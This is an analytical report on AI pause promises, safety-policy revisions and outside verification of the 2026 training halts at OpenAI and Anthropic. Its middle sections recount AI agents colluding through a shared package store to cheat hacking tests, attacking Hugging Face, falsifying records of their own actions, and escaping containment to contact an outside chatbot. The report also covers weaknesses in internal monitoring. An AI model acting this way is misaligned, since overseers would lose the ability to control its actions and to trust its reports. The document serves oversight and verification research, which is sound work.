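Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the letter lacked technical detail. But he said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", and in May he told a Senate committee that it had no plans to start in the next six months. If that was accurate, OpenAI would have appeared to comply with the letter to an outsider checking only for GPT-5. But OpenAI had not agreed to pause and could have started training the next day, so an outsider could not have distinguished a pause from a gap between projects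 by looking only at the company's conduct.

The 2023 proposal did not achieve what it asked for, since the laboratories did not stop and governments did not step in. This was not a failed pause, however, because no laboratory ever committed to one. Musk broke no promise by building xAI, since he had asked for a pause that covered everybody, and signing such a request doesn't oblige anyone to stop alone.

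### Promises with a trigger instead of a date

On 19 September 2023, three days before the six months would have run out, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set no date for a pause, but Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet its own safety rules. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

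The rules were grouped into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model.

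The company planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing. The tests would raise an alarm at some level T, leaving a sixfold safety buffer before the danger level, 6T. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below T and is next tested at almost 4T, when the alarm sounds and training stops before reaching 6T.

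These numbers were much more precise than anything in the 2023 letter, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and kept the buffer for about a year. According to Anthropic's online policy history (2026), its first-year review found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that the tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold figure because its methods could not support confident predictions of that kind. It also lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six.

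Other companies followed with their own policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The April 2025 edition requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the highest risk level, "Critical", until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. In the first edition, from May 2024, the company wrote that if its safeguards were not ready, it would put development or deployment on hold or add further protocols. By February 2025, it said only that its response "may" involve a hold.

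### Clauses about competitors

In a footnote to its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic ruled out relaxing its safeguards merely because other companies' models were dangerous too, since that could start a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. If AI could help with the defence, Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

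The second version of the policy widened the exception. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the risk it added would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

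OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 edition of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

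OpenAI's clause can apply only after a rival releases something, whereas Anthropic's 2025 clause could apply on a forecast that a competitor was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI's condition is easier to monitor because a release is public, while a forecast depends on what one company believes about another's unreleased work.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the general promise to pause. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company sets out measures it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risks low, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

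Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. One test for such a model is whether it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is whether AI has doubled the speed of progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so at double the speed it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

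In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay "as needed" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and can't make that argument, which is also when a pause would harm Anthropic the most. The company adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but doesn't commit to it.

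Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had not produced the clear warnings it expected. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. American politics had turned against regulation. No company could achieve alone some of the security that the old policy seemed to require for later models, and the RAND Corporation had judged the strictest standard "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without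 regulators.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He describes the pressure on any company that must judge for itself whether to pause. Anthropic knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could force it to stop and badly damage the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but an outsider would have trouble confirming that. He also wrote that he did not believe any leading company would pause for long because of such a policy. OpenAI's short training pauses came some months later, in August and September.

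The critics mostly did not ask Anthropic to keep the old policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thinks the company was right to admit that it would not keep its promises, but that it still broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of Anthropic, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. When a sceptic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions "are very clear". Mowshowitz expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

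Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment. Williams and Freund take a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI. They note that the competitor clause had made the commitments conditional in principle, and that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. They were unhappy at first about losing the pause commitment but came to prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They too worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

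Anthropic's old policy supports the critics on the main point. In 2023 the company allowed itself an exception for a near-apocalyptic emergency, but by 2026 ordinary competition was enough to justify one. The change is closest to an open withdrawal from the promise before any pause had begun, not a covert breach. Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained a model the old policy would have forbidden.

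### How one defection releases the others

Competitor clauses link the companies' promises together. Suppose that five companies each have a 10% chance, in a given year and independently, of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. These figures are invented. If all five promises are unconditional, an average of half a company a year breaks its promise. The chance that at least one does is:

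1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If every company's policy lets it relax its safeguards after a single bad release by any of them, all five are free to do so in 41% of years. The average number of companies no longer bound therefore rises from 0.5 to about two.

Stricter clauses help less when other companies have looser ones. Suppose company A is reckless, B's clause frees it after one bad release by a competitor, and C's frees it after two. A's release frees B but not C. If B then releases a model with weaker safeguards, that counts as the second bad release, and C is freed too.

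Requiring each company to add only a little to the total risk doesn't reliably stop this either. If four companies follow the first in turn, and each adds 10% to the risk already present, each can call its own addition small, but together they raise the total by 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46).

Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards based on a forecast about a rival could fail even if no company is reckless. Two companies might each wrongly believe that the other was about to cross a threshold without safeguards, and both relax their own, causing the defection they had predicted. Better verification could prevent this, because a company that could see its rival was complying would have no grounds to invoke the clause.

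The case for such clauses is that without them careful companies stop and careless ones take the lead. METR, the non-profit evaluator that developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky in 2023, included such a clause in its original proposal, but required any company that used it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. That would at least have made the defection open, though Karnofsky now doubts that anyone would have been alarmed.

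### What a revision tells a monitor

By its own account, Anthropic changed its promise before its models reached the higher levels where keeping it would have been hardest. Anyone could read the new text that day, without inspections or satellite images. A rewritten promise can therefore be a sign that a pause has failed, even before any forbidden training takes place.

It is an imperfect signal. Eisenhower too withdrew a promise, at the end of 1959, while continuing to behave as if it held, and it was the Soviet Union that resumed testing first. As an illustration, suppose that companies loosen their policies before 60% of withdrawals, but also in 20% of the periods when no withdrawal follows. If the chance of withdrawal was 10% to begin with, a loosened policy raises it to:

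(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

That is enough to justify asking questions, though not to conclude that the company is about to defect.

Monitors would also have to work out which revisions matter. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and most did not change the pause clause. But a company can make a pause less likely without changing that clause, by redefining the danger threshold or the safeguards it must have ready. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It said the threats did not warrant protection against such insiders. That may well be right, but the change still reduced the security Anthropic needed to have in place to keep training.

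Outsiders may also get little warning of a change. Until 2026 Anthropic promised to publish changes to its safety policy before they took effect. Under version 3.4 it may publish them on the same day, which would be less notice than the two days the Soviet Union gave before resuming nuclear tests in 1961. A pause agreement could fix this by requiring, say, ninety days' notice of any change and keeping the old terms binding until the notice period ended.

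## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and what outsiders could check

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI halted some of its training or testing three times, and Anthropic did so once. Each halt followed incidents in which AI agents (models that can run code and use other software) did things their developers had not authorised. Neither company had promised these halts in advance, apart from the general terms of its safety policies, so ending one early would not have broken a promise. The halts are nevertheless the closest leading AI companies have come to an AI pause, and outsiders know about them mainly from the companies' announcements.

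### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent receives a flaw in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what happened next. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on those looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

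The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating. On 11 July some of them began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part before the attack wound down the next day. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

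Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. Anyone using a company's logs to confirm a pause has to allow for such falsification.

### Three halts at OpenAI

OpenAI describes its first response to the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart. The account gives no dates. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model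 training.

OpenAI described a halt to inference and Altman described a halt to training, but both can be right. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The attempts are inference, and many of them use tools, so a company that stops its models from using tools also stops much of its RL. The halt would not affect a model's initial training on text, which needs no tools.

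At about the same time, OpenAI took the smaller step of pausing the use of a model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains that staff lost access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI used what it had learned to build new tests.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for release. It described the pause in the past tense and gave no start or end date, so outsiders apparently heard of it only when it was over. OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. The largest planned RL run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting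 to move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs went ahead, as did some Astra training that already met the new security rules.

On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra "may" be at that level, where the framework calls for a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Whether the rest of Astra's training complied depends on whether "may" is enough to trigger the halt and on when OpenAI specified its safeguards, neither of which an outsider could determine.

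The third halt began on 20 September, after an internal research model found a gap in the filters that were supposed to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

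This time OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The public learned of the pause about five days later, while it was still in force. It did not cover less capable models or products already on sale. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives 1 October as the end of the pause. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, and planned a new training run instead.

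OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes one change, an offline training environment that the company tested by having its strongest models try to break out. According to a Japanese news report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), research jobs now have a mechanism that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The stop in September took two and a half hours. A faster cutoff helps a pause start on time, but it can't show that the jobs stay off. An evaluator could at least test the cutoff with an unannounced drill, comparing the time of the order with the time the chips went idle.

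### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the beginning of September. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic said that the model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet. The company built a system to block escape attempts and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Nolan does not give the dates of the pause or name the paused models.

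The timing of Anthropic's pause is odd. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic relied on a 186-page risk report and considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as its measures held. If "several weeks" means at least three, and Anthropic's pause fell between late July and the start of September, then it was under way about a week before the Axios article. Anthropic's stated position and the account of its pause could both be accurate if, for example, they concerned different models, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they were.

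### What outsiders had to go on

The best outside evidence from that summer is about the attack, not the pause that followed. It comes from a 91-page report by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last on 15 and 16 August. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, so they may well have been in the building while the training was stopped. But OpenAI had limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its plans for fixing the problem, so their report can't be used to confirm that anything stopped.

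OpenAI gave the outsiders considerable access. It provided about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, and when they pointed out that the data was incomplete, it invited them back and supplied more. They still missed a small part of the activity. They also had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the reading, because the transcripts were so long.

Outsiders can see when a company delays a product. On 28 September, during its third pause, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay is weak evidence that OpenAI had paused training, because a company can keep training a model after postponing its release.

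Employees are probably a better source. A company that falsely claimed to have stopped training would need the researchers working on those runs to keep quiet. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a way of slowing AI development, so some of them would have had the knowledge and motive to object. An outright lie is therefore unlikely. But employees might not object if the pause was real but narrower than it sounded, because they might see the announcement as an honest summary.

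Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Checking a two-week halt

Consider a hypothetical company with 100,000 H100s that promises to do no reinforcement learning on its unreleased models for fourteen days. It lets an evaluator see any internal record.

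The evaluator starts with a list of all the company's chips, including rented ones, and a digital fingerprint of each model's latest checkpoint. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from that file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When the halt ends, the evaluator checks that training restarts from the same checkpoint. If it does, the company has not secretly continued that training run and then used the result, though it could still have trained a copy under another name.

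To look for a copy, the evaluator compares the job schedule, which lists the work assigned to each chip, with measurements of how busy each chip was. Any chip that was busy without an assigned job needs an explanation. The evaluator can also use staff accounts to see who launched each job, and ask them what it was for. For example, the evaluator would have reason to question an RL researcher who launched forty "customer service" jobs during the halt.

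These records have to match closely. Over fourteen days the company has:

100,000 chips × 336 hours = 33.6 million chip-hours

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 560,000 chip-hours if the chips work at half their top speed, which is one sixtieth of the total. An evaluator who can account for 98% of the computing could therefore still miss a forbidden run of that size.

The company might also label forbidden training as permitted work, in which case the totals would match. The evaluator would then have to open some of the jobs and look at the code and the outputs. Suppose that 5,000 jobs ran during the halt and that ten of them together made up the forbidden run. If the evaluator inspects 200 jobs at random, the chance of picking at least one of the ten is:

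1 − (1 − 10/5,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

It is much better to pick 200 chip-hours at random and inspect whichever job each one belonged to, because large jobs then come up more often:

1 − (1 − 1/60)²⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

Both figures assume that the evaluator will recognise disguised training when they see it, and that the records are accurate. The second assumption is now doubtful even for an honest company. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system. Later that month it reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Records kept by someone else, such as a cloud supplier's invoices or an electricity bill, are harder for the company or its models to alter, but much less detailed. Evidence from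 the chips would help more, if engineers can make it trustworthy.

Even perfect records of the listed chips would miss a run on unlisted chips. They would also show nothing wrong if the company spent the two weeks on the initial training of its next model, which the promise allows, or on preparing data and tasks for an RL run planned for day fifteen. The halt could then delay the next model by much less than two weeks. The company might also have had no RL scheduled for those two weeks, so the evaluator should ask for the schedule as it stood before the announcement.

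### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. The main argument for them is that dangerous behaviour can appear long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the usual practice of testing a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. The same argument applies to a pause, because the models whose training is supposed to stop are unfinished. When Dario Amodei announced the idea in September, he called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments".

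Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. The Ukrainian reporter Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

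OpenAI signed up four assessors a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI) names them, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the description of each one's work.

| Assessor | Subject | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
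| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records, for that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal |

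OpenAI gives outside assessors less access than Anthropic does. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although Altman had promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff and decides on each request for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

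OpenAI also has more control over what its assessors publish. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI's rules provide for "responsible disclosure periods", so findings may come out late. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full findings.

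The Transluce restriction is the most serious for checking a pause, because the models in a halted training run are unreleased. METR could probably tell from checkpoint dates whether the one run it examines had stopped, but not whether another had started elsewhere. None of the four has the job of accounting for OpenAI's chips. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed to investigate a halt, if the tools it shares with the company's risk assessors include the job schedule.

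Publishing the evidence would be harder. Anthropic says it can't publicly share compute and training information because it is commercially sensitive, but an evaluator would need exactly that information to prove a halt. A similar limit applied to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not only the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier. If METR confirmed a pause on such terms, the public would have to rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, but a rival company or a foreign government might not accept it.

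### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Both work on the premises, see internal records and talk to staff. But the law gives bank examiners the right to be there, and the regulator can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can't order it to do anything. Gyges (2026) complains in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

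METR publishes its findings, a freedom bank examiners normally don't have. This suits a pause quite well, because the other parties need to know whether to keep complying, and they can respond to a violation even if METR can't. But a company about to break a pause could first ask its evaluators to leave. A pause agreement could count that as a breach in itself, like a refused inspection.

### How independent the evaluators are

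Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

Money is less of a problem, because METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which came to about $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation. But METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could manage without free credits.

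An outside evaluator needs the company to grant it access. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This pressure would be even stronger if an evaluator had to accuse its host of breaking a pause.

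METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's loss of its veto over reviews also matters, because readers can't know whether a company with a veto has suppressed an unfavourable review. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published on 20 October, still came under the old terms, which allowed Anthropic to block it entirely. Anthropic removed nothing from it.

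Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If tests were repeatable, an evaluator's friendships would also matter less, because a second team could check the first team's work.

A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The commenter suggested that if companies would not grant this voluntarily, the law should require it after any sufficiently serious incident. Compulsory access would remove much of the pressure that Wijk and colleagues describe, because a company that disliked the last report could not refuse the next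 investigation.

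## The promises of September 2026 to slow down

Dario Amodei published Anthropic's plan for slowing AI on 12 September 2026, and leading figures at three rival companies endorsed it the same day. Embedded evaluators are the only part that Anthropic has promised to carry out alone. None of the four companies gave a speed, a date or a limit on its own training, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether any of them has slowed down.

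### What each company said

Anthropic had raised the idea in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company thought that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. It thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories to take part, and rules on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it. OpenAI argued in the same week that democratic governments should set the rules, and that the pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

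On 28 July staff from several companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down, so no company could break the statement's terms.

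In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says that the industry must slow down and gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face made him fear that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

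The plan has three steps. First, each company lets in embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says this will need government help because some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, whose progress limits how far American companies can slow down. Amodei adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

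Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and that Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to follow Anthropic on evaluators. He said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

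On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: checks on models during training and use, an internal team that tests those checks, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. None of them concerns speed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding".

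*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei's second essay, came out in November and proposes a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit, meant to keep AI from taking over its own development completely, and require pacing across the industry. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary actions "first steps" towards this framework, which the company hopes "to formalize over time". The most concrete of these is the METR team that began work in October. Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable", so neither essay is a promise to pause.

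| Who | What they promised or endorsed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for Anthropic | Embedded evaluators now; limits on speed if others and governments join | Any figure for the limits, and any limit on Anthropic alone |
| Altman, for OpenAI | Evaluators; agreement that the frontier needs pacing | How much slower, and from when |
| Musk, for SpaceXAI | Agreement with Amodei | Any action |
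| Hassabis, for Google DeepMind | Agreement with the direction | Any action, and the details |
| The accord's signatories, who also included Meta and the chip maker Nvidia | Four layers of control and regular meetings | Speed |

Anthropic's promise about evaluators is more specific than the promises about speed. If the company took away the METR team's laptops, everybody could see that it had broken its promise, but no similar event would show that a promise about speed had been broken.

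### Slower than an unknown speed

Altman has said that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be. Like any promise of pacing, this compares progress with a speed that nobody will observe. OpenAI can say that even enormous advances in 2027 would have been larger without the slowdown, while a critic can attribute small advances to research getting harder. Amodei's essay has the same problem. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities, but nobody could confirm the gain without knowing when models would otherwise have reached them.

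A forecast made before the slowdown could stand in for the speed companies would have reached without it, if the companies agreed on what to forecast. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that the September call left open how to measure pace. Ten weeks later, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed a measure and published OpenAI's figures for it.

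The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Pretraining is a model's initial training on text, in which it learns to predict the next token. To measure the loss, a developer gives the model text that it hasn't seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(average of log p)

A lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model at 0.76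 gave it 47%. A model between 0.70 and 0.68 would give it about 50%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The table shows what a hypothetical promise by OpenAI to halve its speed would mean with three baselines, and how long the company would then take to get from 0.76 to 0.70. The third baseline is invented and assumes that AI's help with research would otherwise have doubled the recent speed.

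| Baseline | Fall in loss per year | Half of that | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 5½ years |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.078 | 9 months |
| Recent speed, doubled | 0.312 | 0.156 | 4½ months |

With the third baseline, OpenAI could keep its promise by carrying on as it has since February. Even with the second, it would be moving three and a half times as fast as it did before 2026, and could still correctly say it had slowed down.

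### Why the sevenfold acceleration can't settle it

The acceleration began seven months before Amodei's essay, so it isn't evidence that anyone broke a promise made in September. Very little of the data is from after the promise, and even that may reflect earlier work. Cotra and Denain plot each model at its release date, and a company may finish pretraining months before release.

GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale since November, may have been pretrained before the pledge. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), guesses in *gw's Shortform* that it shares its pretraining with the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. OpenAI published that solution on 8 September, four days before the pledge, so if the guess is right, GPT-6.2 is not evidence of how fast OpenAI has pretrained models since. OpenAI also gave a figure for an unreleased internal model with an even lower loss.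 Cotra and Denain left that model out of their fit, and without its training dates nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it was trained before or after 12 September.

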